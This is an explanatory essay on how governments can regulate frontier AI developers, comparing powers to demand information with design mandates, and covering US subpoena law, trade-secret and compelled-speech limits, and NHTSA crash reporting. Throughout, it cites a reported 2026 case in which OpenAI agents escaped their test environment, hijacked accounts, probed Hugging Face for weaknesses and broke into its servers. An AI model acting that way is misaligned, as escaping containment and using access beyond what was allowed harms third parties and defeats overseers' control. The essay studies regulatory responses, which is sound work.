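# Regulating AI developers: powers to demand information compared with rules that dictate design

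## Asking for information and dictating design

Governments have two basic tools for regulating AI developers. One is an information-gathering power, which is legal authority to make a firm answer questions, file reports or hand over documents, without requiring it to change its product. The other is a design mandate, a rule that requires or forbids a particular feature or method of construction in a product. Both are much older than AI. US securities law has required companies to file annual and quarterly reports since 1934, and car makers have long had to fit particular equipment. Legislators now apply both tools to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

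### One hazard and two responses

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to take actions such as running commands, opening accounts and sending requests to other computers. Agents sometimes act outside their task. In July 2026, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*, two of OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environment and got into the servers of Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share models and datasets.

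Suppose a regulator responds by ordering every frontier developer to report each event in which an agent acted outside its task, with the logs and an account of the cause. The order does not require any change to the agents. The regulator learns how many such events were reported and what caused some of them, and it can compare firms, much as the US vehicle-safety agency does with reports of crashes involving automated driving. The order would not have prevented the first break-in, but it might help prevent another.

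Suppose the regulator instead mandates a design, requiring every agent under test to run on machines with no route to the internet. If that safeguard works, it prevents the event everywhere, including at firms that never thought about the problem. If agents find a way around it, every developer will have installed the same failed safeguard, and in the meantime the rule will have banned tests that need an internet connection. A design mandate therefore depends on the regulator knowing which safeguard to require. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems include some design mandates.

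California responded to the hack by demanding information from OpenAI and then suing it. The state already had a reporting law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), but state officials said the hack did not meet its reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. A reporting law yields information only about incidents that meet its threshold. According to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena to compel details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. In November Bonta sued, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Bonta is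 asking a court to decide, after the damage, roughly what a design mandate would have settled beforehand, though the suit is not itself a mandate.

### The scale from disclosure to design

Regulators have a range of options between asking for information and dictating design. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a firm's work they apply to: planning, acting, or producing outputs, which include harms to other people as well as goods for sale. A design mandate, which they call technology-based regulation, applies to the acting stage and fixes the equipment or the steps. A performance standard applies to the output stage. It sets a result the product must reach in a test and leaves the method to the maker. A management-based rule applies to the planning stage. It requires the firm to plan for and control its own risks, but the government fixes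 neither the design nor the result.

For the escaping agent, the four instruments might look like this:

| Instrument | Duty on the developer | What the developer still decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information-gathering power | Report every event in which an agent acted outside its task | Everything about the product |
| Management-based rule | Study how agents could leave their task, write a plan to control it, keep records | Which safeguards to use, and where to set the limits |
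| Performance standard | Show that the agent stays inside its test environment in a set number of trials | How to achieve that |
| Design mandate | Run every agent under test on machines with no route to the internet | Only what the rule leaves open |

Performance standards date back at least to the Code of Hammurabi, which required a builder to make the walls of a house solid (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, *Performance-Based Regulation*, 2003). The article's modern example is vegetation beside a railway track. A loose standard would forbid vegetation that becomes a fire hazard or blocks the view, but the railway and the inspector could disagree about what counts. A tight standard would require vegetation to be kept at least three feet from the track, which an inspector can measure.

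Stephen Breyer, later a US Supreme Court justice, contrasted performance standards with design standards in his 1982 book *Regulation and Its Reform*. According to Noll (1982), a review with the same title, the book aimed to classify regulatory programs and identify candidates for reform. Coglianese and Nash quote Breyer as saying that a performance standard "permits flexibility and change", but that such standards are "often difficult to enforce" because somebody first has to devise a good test.

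Meat inspection is an example of a management-based rule used where a test is hard to devise. US inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not detect microbes. Since 1996 the Department of Agriculture has required meat and poultry processors to map their production, find the points at which they can control a hazard, set a limit at each point, and correct the process when it exceeds the limit. The firm chooses the limits and needs no prior approval for its plan, but inspectors can read the plan and the records and take their own samples. Other management-based rules are weaker. Coglianese and Lazer describe a Massachusetts law that requires firms to plan to reduce their use of toxic chemicals but does not require them to carry out the plan.

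Few rules are purely performance standards or purely design standards. The Mercatus Center quotes the Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead article, which calls the two "end points along a spectrum", and adds a joke from the Federal Aviation Administration that the purest performance standard is "Be safe." A performance standard for a single pump in a factory, by contrast, may leave the engineer almost no choice, so the label on a rule is a poor guide to how much freedom it allows.

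Disclosure is a little hard to place on the scale because its role depends on its purpose. Coglianese and Lazer treat it as a goal when the purpose is to inform the public, and the regulator must still choose an instrument for reaching that goal. When the purpose is to make managers notice the harm their firm does, they treat it as an elementary form of management-based regulation. This second case matters for agents because a developer that must report its agents' escapes needs a way to detect them, which it may not have had before.

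### What the developer knows

A frontier AI developer knows much more about its systems than a regulator does, a gap economists call information asymmetry. The developer has the training records, the internal test results, the logs of what its agents did, and staff who can interpret those logs. A regulator without special powers sees only the released product and whatever the developer publishes.

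OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's servers in July. In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked user accounts and looked for vulnerabilities in the site as early as May. If OpenAI's staff had noticed the probing and reported it then, an authority would have had nearly two months to ask about it before the break-in.

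Developers do not always have the information that a regulator demands. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) puts unexpected capabilities first among the problems that frontier models pose: a dangerous ability can arise without anyone predicting it, and can go undetected. A developer cannot disclose a fact that nobody has looked for, and it may not look very hard. Coglianese and Lazer argue that a firm often understands better than the government how its behaviour leads to harm, but lacks the motive to pay for reducing that harm or to reveal what it knows.

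Coglianese and Lazer propose a two-part test for choosing a regulatory instrument. Design mandates work best where firms are alike and their technology is stable, because one good solution then fits every firm for years. Performance standards need results that the government can measure cheaply. Where neither condition holds, they see a strong case for management-based rules. Frontier AI seems close to this case. There are few firms, but their methods change quickly, and it is still difficult to measure whether an agent is safe. Applying the framework to AI is an inference, though, since it was built on food, chemicals and pollution.

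*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses a hypothetical rule to show how an early design mandate can go wrong. The rule requires developers to fine-tune their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. It would have seemed sensible in 2023, when much of the work on making models refuse harmful requests relied on this method. But the 2024 paper cites research suggesting that a different technique, which acts on a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour, might work better. The mandate would have tied every developer to the older method and given them less reason to look for a newer one.

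A badly chosen question does less damage than a badly chosen design rule. It wastes staff time, and the regulator can rewrite it. This is the main argument for asking first, and it is a good one, but the hazard continues while the regulator learns. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and eleven others, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Acting early risks entrenching policies that do not work, and waiting may leave society exposed. The paper treats SB 53 as an attempt to ease the dilemma by generating evidence for later policy. That depends on the evidence arriving, and the law's reporting duty did not cover the largest incident of its first year.

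### Telling the regulator and telling the public

An information-gathering power runs to a regulator. Publication is a separate step, which some laws add, and it serves a different purpose.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose that developers report details of training runs, such as a model's architecture, data and computing power, only to the government. They would also share risk assessments, safeguards, incidents and near misses (harms that did not materialise) with other developers and independent experts. A developer would receive this second kind of information only if it contributed its own. Kolt and colleagues concede that the categories overlap. For example, a technique for making a model behave well controls a risk but is also part of what the model can do, so it is unclear whether competitors should see it.

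Public disclosure gives outsiders something to check. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not published them for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group needed no subpoena because it could compare OpenAI's commitment with what was on the company's website.

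A company will not willingly publish material that would help a rival or an attacker, but this is often what a regulator most needs to see. Confidential disclosure can give the regulator access to it, but the public then has to trust that the regulator reads the reports, understands them and keeps them secure. Kolt and colleagues list the qualities a government recipient needs, including technical competence, information security and independence, and say that governments have yet to develop this combination.

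### The arguments of 2023 and 2024

Much of the vocabulary in the current debate over frontier AI comes from a few papers published in these two years. Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks for regulation: a process for setting safety standards, "regulatory visibility" into what developers are doing, and means of enforcing the standards. Visibility could come from voluntary disclosure, mandatory reports, audits, or legal protection for whistleblowers. They warned that without it, regulators may focus on the wrong things or write rules that backfire. Kolt and colleagues later gave the example of early drafts of the EU AI Act, which did not address foundation models, the broadly trained systems behind today's chatbots.

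The 2023 paper treats visibility as the first part of a larger scheme, because all administrative enforcement depends on adequate information. It also discusses fines and even licences to deploy a model, though it reserves licences for the highest-risk activities. Some of its 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that such a regime would cover. That is a reason to read the proposals with some care, though it doesn't refute them, and people inside those firms did know the technology best.

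Schuett and colleagues also considered how specific the requirements should be. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle. A rule tells drivers exactly what is required and the police can enforce it cheaply, but it can go out of date and it encourages box-ticking. A principle adapts better but costs more to enforce. For frontier AI, they recommended starting mostly with principles, such as a duty to keep risks at an acceptable level, under close oversight, while governments urgently build up expertise. The requirements would become more rule-like as good practice emerged. Close oversight would mean investigative powers and perhaps regulators based permanently in the developers' offices.

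Their axis runs from broad to precise requirements, which is separate from the scale from disclosure to design. A reporting duty, for example, can be a very precise rule. They were wary of detailed rules about safety practices, but they thought governments could already specify the categories of information that developers should report.

The paper lists seven assumptions behind its recommendation, including that the risks are poorly understood, safety practices are immature, and regulators lack expertise and access to information. The most important is that regulators can judge a company's safety practices more easily than they can prescribe them. That seems plausible, since an examiner can mark an essay without being able to write it, but it fails if regulators cannot understand the practices they are judging. Another assumption is that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest.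 According to the paper, it is unclear whether this favours principles or rules, because a firm that cannot be trusted to interpret a principle may also game a rule. Regulation of nuclear power in the United States moved in the opposite direction to the one recommended, from concrete rules written by in-house experts toward principles, and the paper says that starting mainly with rules might suit AI too if its assumptions turn out to be wrong.

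### Four questions for any instrument

These arguments leave four questions to ask about any particular power or rule. The first is what information it gives the regulator. An order to report agent incidents provides only those that fit its definition and that the developer has noticed, while a mandate to isolate agents during testing provides very little beyond proof of compliance.

A rule that dictates design changes the product directly, whereas a report changes something only if somebody acts on it or if compiling it alarms the firm's own managers.

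Regulatory capture happens when regulation serves the interests of the regulated firms, or of another narrow group, instead of the public's. A firm can influence a reporting duty by shaping the definition of an incident, and a design mandate by steering it toward a safeguard the firm already sells. Politicians can distort either one by choosing whom to investigate. Capture can be hard to recognise from outside. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August 2026. The company may have learned something from those incidents, but stricter rules may also burden it less than a smaller competitor, and the request alone doesn't show which motive mattered more.

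The two approaches also differ in how soon they take effect and how long they stay useful as the technology changes. An order to report agent incidents can outlast several generations of models if it defines incidents broadly enough, but the regulator learns of an escape only after it has happened. A mandated safeguard can work from the first day, but it stops working once an agent learns to get past it.

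## What the law lets a regulator demand, and on what conditions

A regulator that wants information about escaped AI agents needs a statute that authorizes its demand, and the demand must meet conditions that courts have set. For a US federal agency, those conditions are easy to meet as long as the answers stay inside government, and much easier than the conditions for telling a developer how to build its product. They are stricter when the law makes the developer publish its answers, and a federal appeals court is now deciding a case about how much stricter.

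### The parts of an order

An agency needs authority from Congress before it can order a firm to report every event in which an agent acted outside its task. Lawyers call such an order an administrative subpoena if the agency can issue it without first asking a court or grand jury. In a study that Congress ordered in 2000, the U.S. Department of Justice counted about 335 powers of this kind and found no consistent pattern among them. Some let one official sign the order, some require a vote, and some forbid senior officials to delegate the decision. The agency's lawyers have to find a power that covers both the subject and the type of firm.

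The agency can then name a single firm or a whole class of firms as recipients, and it does not have to suspect any of them of breaking the law.

An order should define the event, state a period and ask for particular logs, because a demand for "everything about agent safety" would invite the objection that it is too vague or too broad. Some powers cover only documents that already exist, while others, such as the FTC's 6(b) order, can require a firm to write a new account. The power to require a new account matters a lot for agent incidents, because the log shows what the agent did but somebody has to work out why.

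An order also sets a deadline, which firms often negotiate, and may require answers under oath or a certification signed by a company officer. Even without an oath, a general federal statute makes it a crime to knowingly give an agency materially false information. Certification gives a named officer a reason to check the answers before the company submits them.

General federal laws provide some of the confidentiality for information that companies give regulators. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose such material without authority, but neither law protects it from hackers.

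If a firm refuses to answer, the agency generally has to ask a federal district court to enforce its order, or ask the Attorney General to go to court on its behalf. If the request goes through the Attorney General, government lawyers review the agency's order first and may decline to pursue it. In court, the judge orders the firm to explain why it should not comply. If the explanation fails, the judge orders it to comply. The firm can appeal the judge's order at once, and it risks punishment for contempt of court if it still refuses.

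Some statutes add fines for not answering, and some agencies have other means of pressure. The Department of Justice cites the Federal Maritime Commission, which can suspend a shipping line's tariff for failing to supply information and then fine it up to $50,000 for each shipment it carries during the suspension. Other statutes contain no enforcement procedure, so an order under them may be little more than a request.

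### The *Morton Salt* test

The Supreme Court set the basic test in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), after the FTC ordered salt producers to report on how they were complying with an earlier decree. A court should enforce a demand if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is "reasonably relevant". The Court added that an agency may demand information just out of "official curiosity", because it has a legitimate interest in checking that companies are obeying the law.

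The order on agent incidents would probably pass if a statute made the agency responsible for AI safety, because a developer could tell which events the order covered and the logs are clearly relevant. Without such a statute, the order would fail at the first step, however sensible its questions were.

An agency does not need probable cause, the level of suspicion police need for a search warrant, to issue a subpoena. The Supreme Court explained in *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946) that this is because the agency may be using the subpoena to find out whether there is anything to suspect. According to Justia's summary of the case, the privilege against self-incrimination does not protect corporate records, and the Fourth Amendment, if it applies at all, guards only against demands that are too vague or too broad.

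A later case, *United States v. Powell* (1964), lists four signs of good faith. The agency must have a legitimate purpose, ask for material relevant to it, not already hold that material, and follow its own procedures. Judges apply these tests leniently to agencies. They accept the agency's view of relevance unless it is "obviously wrong", and a firm that alleges bad faith must show that the agency as an institution acted in bad faith, not just one official.

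A firm usually cannot object until the agency goes to court, but demands that threaten free speech are an exception. When the FTC demanded documents from Media Matters, a group that monitors the press, a district judge found that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's speech and blocked it. An appeals court refused, two to one, to lift the block, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reports that the FTC withdrew the demand in April 2026, saying that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter.

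The Supreme Court widened this route in 2026. According to King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026), the Court unanimously held that a subpoena for sensitive donor information harmed the recipient enough to let it sue before any state court had ordered it to comply. Most demands to AI developers would not obviously qualify, since they seek records such as incident logs rather than donor lists. But a developer that had publicly criticised an administration and then received an unusually broad order could cite the decision as precedent.

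### Ten or more persons

The Paperwork Reduction Act also requires a federal agency to get approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, before putting identical questions to ten or more persons, a term that includes companies. The agency publishes the planned questions for 60 days of comment, then submits them to OMB, which allows another 30 days of comment. The process usually takes several months. If the agency skips it, nobody can be penalised for failing to answer.

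There are probably fewer than ten frontier developers, depending on where one draws the line, so an agency could write to all of them and apparently avoid the process entirely. That would be a big advantage in a field where new generations of models can arrive only a few months apart.

OMB's regulations, however, presume that a demand addressed to all or a substantial majority of an industry involves ten or more persons, whatever the actual count. An agency that wrote to every firm in a seven-firm industry would have to overcome that presumption. It might argue that the industry is AI software in general, of which the seven firms are a small part, but the firms could contest this. The regulations also count recipients over twelve months, so an agency can't stay below ten by sending the same questions to five firms in spring and another five in autumn.

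A standing duty in a regulation of general application counts as reaching ten or more persons, even if only three firms meet its terms. The ten-person threshold therefore helps a regulator more with one-off orders than with permanent reporting. A separate exemption covers investigations of particular firms. These rules do not bind states such as California.

The threshold may also affect what an agency learns. The agency can most easily stay below it by leaving out a firm, perhaps a smaller developer or one that releases its models for download. That firm's practices may differ most from the others'.

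### What a binding design rule requires

To require developers to test agents only on machines with no route to the internet, the agency needs a statute that lets it set requirements for the product or for how firms develop it; a power to demand information is not enough. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide what such a statute means without deferring to the agency's reading. This makes it riskier to base a design rule for AI on an old law that Congress wrote for something else.

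Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency normally publishes a proposal, invites public comment, considers the comments, and issues a final rule with an explanation. The rule generally takes effect at least 30 days later. Very costly rules also go through White House review of their costs and benefits. Firms can then challenge the rule in court.

The leading test for the agency's reasoning comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a case about the withdrawal of a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts. An agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. It fails the test if it relied on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to attribute to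 expertise. The same test applies when an agency repeals a rule, so an outdated design mandate stays in force until the agency justifies removing it.

To justify the isolation rule, the agency would need evidence that agents escape through internet connections and that isolation prevents this. It would have to weigh the loss of tests that need the internet and explain why a monitored connection would not be enough. If developers submitted data showing that a monitored connection was enough, the agency would have to respond to that data.

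| | Order for information | Design rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority needed | Power to demand information on the subject | Power to set requirements for the product |
| Comment beforehand | Often none below ten recipients; otherwise comment and OMB approval | Published proposal and public comment |
| What the agency must show | A legitimate purpose and relevant questions | Evidence, reasons and answers to serious objections |
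| If the agency loses in court | The firm need not answer, or answers a narrower question | The court usually sets the rule aside or sends it back |

An order to disclose information needs less justification than a rule that dictates design, because it doesn't require the developer to change the product. Also, if an agency had to prove its case before asking for developers' logs, it could never gather the proof. An order can supply the record needed to justify a later rule.

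These procedures bind agencies but not legislatures. Congress or a state legislature can write a design mandate into a statute without publishing evidence or answering comments, and a court will ask only whether the statute conflicts with the Constitution or, for a state law, with federal law.

### Trade secrets and the Takings Clause

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the clause can protect trade secrets. Pesticide makers had to give their data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register a product, and the agency could use the data to approve competitors' products. The Court held that this use could be a taking for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when federal law promised secrecy. Monsanto lost on the data from before and after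 those years because it had no such promise.

Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains how a court would approach a new case. If a regulation destroys all the economic value of the property, the court may find a taking without further inquiry. Otherwise it weighs the loss in value, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the "character" of the government's action. Musser says the meaning of "character" is often mysterious.

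Only one court has struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court rejected a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their ingredients. The two judges in the majority disagreed on why. One thought publishing a secret destroys it completely, and the other thought the law failed the three-factor test. With so few cases, nobody can say with much confidence where the limit lies for AI.

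AI developers have more reason than most firms to bring such a claim. Copyright protects human authorship, so it may not cover a model's weights, the numbers that training produces through a mathematical process. Patents do not suit gains that come from better data and accumulated know-how. Developers are left with trade secrecy, which ends once the information is published. Musser also warns that even general information about how a developer collects data could help an attacker plant poisoned examples where the developer will collect them.

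Information that an agency receives and keeps confidential is still secret, so the Takings Clause is mainly an obstacle to publication. It complicates a common plan for AI regulation: collecting reports in confidence now and publishing the important parts later. Musser suggests that the government could decline to promise secrecy where disclosure is a condition of some benefit, such as a licence to operate a model. Some scholars think this would defeat a takings claim, and others think it would be an unconstitutional condition on the licence. It might also make developers less candid. Musser's other suggestion, creating a way to claim compensation, seems safer. The pesticide law in *Monsanto* sent disputes over the value of data to arbitration, but the Massachusetts law had no such procedure.

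Musser also questions whether disclosure is always the lighter burden. A developer might rather meet a numerical fairness standard, which it can do without showing anyone its training data, than have to describe that data. This is quite plausible for a firm whose value lies in its secrets, and it weakens the assumption that a regulator should always start with transparency because it intrudes least.

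### Compelled speech

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and companies can invoke it. Whether a disclosure requirement survives a challenge depends largely on which test the court applies. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it, and the state usually loses. *Central Hudson*, a 1980 case on commercial speech, requires a substantial interest and means no more extensive than necessary. The test from *Zauderer*, a 1985 case, is easier still for the state to meet and covers factual, uncontroversial disclosures that are not unduly burdensome.

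California lost under the strictest test in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A state law required large social media companies to tell the attorney general how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and the attorney general was to publish the reports. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the law probably compelled companies to express opinions on contested political questions, even though the reports went to an official before they were published.

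The current dispute concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the duty took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to releases from 2022 onward and has no exemption for small firms. The law sets no penalty, so the state would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition statute.

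Elon Musk's xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets and was too vague to follow. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between models, for example by showing whether a model had trained on medical data. He found nothing in the law meant to influence what xAI's models say.

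Bernal then applied *Central Hudson*, and the state won fairly narrowly. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually succeed, but a preliminary injunction requires a likelihood of success. He accepted that the litigation might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers, and noted that "consumer curiosity" alone generally does not justify compelled speech. In *Morton Salt*, by contrast, the curiosity of officials was enough. A regulator may therefore be able to demand information in confidence even where a state could not make the same company publish it.

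Bernal answered the vagueness claim by noting that a precise list of topics follows the loose phrase "high-level summary", and that xAI used the word "dataset" without difficulty in its own complaint. Musser reports that the takings claim failed at this stage because xAI had not shown that the required disclosures threatened any trade secret. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge criticizing xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". Describing its secrets more exactly in court would have risked exposing them, although courts can seal such evidence.

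xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument on November 18, 2026. The company wants strict scrutiny and says that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. California calls the summaries "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. Popular AI found no decision as of November 28. The district court has paused its own proceedings, and developers must still publish the summaries.

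The appeal concerns only whether to block the law for now, but its reasoning could apply much more widely. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear for similar laws already in force. However, the Ninth Circuit has treated some reporting duties differently from others. In November 2026 it allowed California to require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked reporting of indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. If courts make a similar distinction for AI, a duty to report the number of incidents would be easier to defend than a duty to publish a forecast of catastrophic risk.

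The companies' disclosures so far are very general. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data. An illustrator could not use it to find out whether a particular drawing was in the training set. The state can cite this vagueness to argue that the law threatens no secrets, while xAI can cite it to argue that the law does little for consumers.

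### Powers already on the books

The United States has no general statute for frontier AI, so lawyers have looked for older ones that might apply. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) surveyed them for the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*. They thought existing powers could not support a full system for tracking and licensing advanced chips and the training and release of models, but that several could support parts of one.

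| Authority | What it allows | Prospect of use, as judged in July 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Production Act, Title VII | Collecting information from industry | Already in use; more reasonably likely |
| Export Administration Regulations | Requiring licences for some exports, including software and data | Already in use; more likely |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Broad sanctions in an economic emergency | Already in use; more possible |
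| Conditions on federal funding | Attaching rules to contracts and perhaps grants | Reasonably likely |
| FTC consumer protection powers | Industry studies and action against unfair or deceptive practices | Possible for tracking, unlikely for licensing |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Seizing or shutting down electronic devices, possibly computers, in an emergency | Unlikely |

The survey also covers more remote possibilities, such as the Atomic Energy Act and the laws against biological and chemical weapons. Bullock and colleagues deliberately included powers that would face serious legal challenges, so listing a power doesn't mean they expect a court to uphold it.

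The clearest of these powers to demand information is section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute. It lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act, and Congress has widened the Act's definition of national defence several times. The president has delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which has mostly used it to survey industries that matter to defence. Before 2024, the department had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994.

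President Biden's executive order of October 2023 appears to have relied on section 705. It told the Commerce Department to make companies report on the training of powerful models, the ownership and protection of their weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Commerce said that reporting had begun by late January 2024, but it published almost nothing about the requirements, so outsiders could not judge what the department was learning.

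Bullock and colleagues find two of the critics' arguments weak. The first is that the Act was about producing goods, not restricting them, but they regard safety testing as part of making a complex product. The second is that AI was no national emergency, but section 705 does not require one. They take more seriously the objection that earlier surveys each collected information once, while this duty was to continue indefinitely. When President George H.W. Bush signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, he warned that peacetime use of section 705 to collect industrial data would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses. His remark has no legal force, but it shows how unusual a permanent reporting duty was.

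No court ruled on the question, because President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. In 2019 Congress renewed the Act for six years, to September 2025, so any use of section 705 after that date depends on a further extension.

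## Vehicle-safety orders for automated driving

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, has demanded crash reports from companies working on automated driving. It does so under 49 U.S.C. 30166(g), part of the vehicle-safety statute, which lets it order "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions". NHTSA can also demand the answers under oath, hold hearings, and subpoena witnesses and records.

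The statute allows two kinds of order. A special order requires a named firm to answer questions in writing, usually about one product or event. A general order requires the same of a class of firms, and NHTSA can keep it in force for years. A general order to a large class needs OMB's approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, but NHTSA can send a special order to one company within days.

Both kinds of order matter more in the United States than in a country where officials approve a car before it goes on sale. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, as saying that the agency can force a recall but cannot require "some sort of pre-approval" before a launch.

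### One crash under the Standing General Order

The Standing General Order of 2021 covers two technologies. An automated driving system does all the driving within set conditions, as in a robotaxi. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed, but a human driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. NHTSA sent the current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, to every manufacturer and operator on an attached list, which now has 106 names.

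Suppose a robotaxi hits a cyclist in June 2026, and an ambulance takes the cyclist to hospital. The operator must report the crash if its system was driving at impact or at any time in the 30 seconds before it. This includes crashes in which the system hands control to a human at the last moment.

The deadline runs from the moment the company has notice of the crash, and notice can come from the car's own data, a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit, whether or not the company has verified it. If the robotaxi transmits an alert at once, the report is due by Saturday, June 6. Less serious crashes have a later deadline or none at all:

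| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
| Property damage only, if it probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car did the hitting | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

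The company fills in a web form with the make, model and identification number of the car, the type of system in use, the road conditions, the worst injury alleged, whether police are investigating, and a short description of the crash. If it learns later in June that the cyclist has died, it must file an update by July 15. But NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* does not require it to seek further details.

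An NHTSA analyst then reads the report and decides whether to follow it up. The agency may question the company or send crash investigators. If it suspects a defect, it can open a preliminary evaluation, upgrade that to an engineering analysis, and press for a recall. NHTSA also publishes most of the report in a monthly data file. The company can ask the agency to withhold three fields: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the narrative.

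These reports sometimes contain facts that only the company could have known. Police attributed a fatal crash in Clute, Texas, to a medical episode. Tesla reported to NHTSA that its driver assistance was "verified engaged" at 104 miles per hour, according to *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash* (Lambert, 2026). The two accounts are compatible, and Tesla's report does not establish that the software caused the crash, but it gives investigators a reason to examine the software's role.

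### The 2025 amendment

Until June 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and ten days to file an update. The third amendment replaced this with the single five-day deadline. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), filed with OMB to renew the order, explains that the one-day rule forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency's own follow-up often began several days later. NHTSA adds that most companies contact it directly about particularly noteworthy crashes anyway, but this is the weakest of its reasons because a company with something to hide is the least likely to do so.

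The amendment also shortened the form, ended monthly reports from companies with nothing to report, and ended reports of the same crash by several companies unless they had different information. NHTSA estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year complying with the order, down 39 percent from 31,319. Abolished categories of paperwork account for 5,639 of the 12,111 hours cut. The rest comes partly from narrower duties, but also from more practised staff and better estimates, so the amendment explains only part of the reduction. At NHTSA's wage figures, the remaining work costs about $2.4 million a year, or about $22,000 for each of roughly 110 companies.

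The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most large carmakers, welcomed the changes but called the estimate far too low. NHTSA allows two hours for each report filed, but carmakers also have to examine the crashes they don't report, to confirm that no report is required. The alliance says its industry filed an average of about 18,000 injury, death and property-damage claims and notices a year from 2018 to 2022 under an older reporting scheme. Many involved cars without driver assistance, but carmakers still have to check them. This criticism of the estimate is fair. The alliance also argues that a duty that will soon cover most new cars should go through full rulemaking, with public comment on the duty itself.

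The alliance's main request is to drop Level 2 reports altogether. Roughly half of new vehicles in the 2025 model year offered hands-on steering assistance combined with adaptive cruise control, and the alliance says NHTSA would still have the older scheme and consumer complaints. This argument is hard to accept because, by NHTSA's account, reports under the older scheme arrive quarterly, do not identify cars with driver assistance, and cover a death only if somebody has already alleged a defect.

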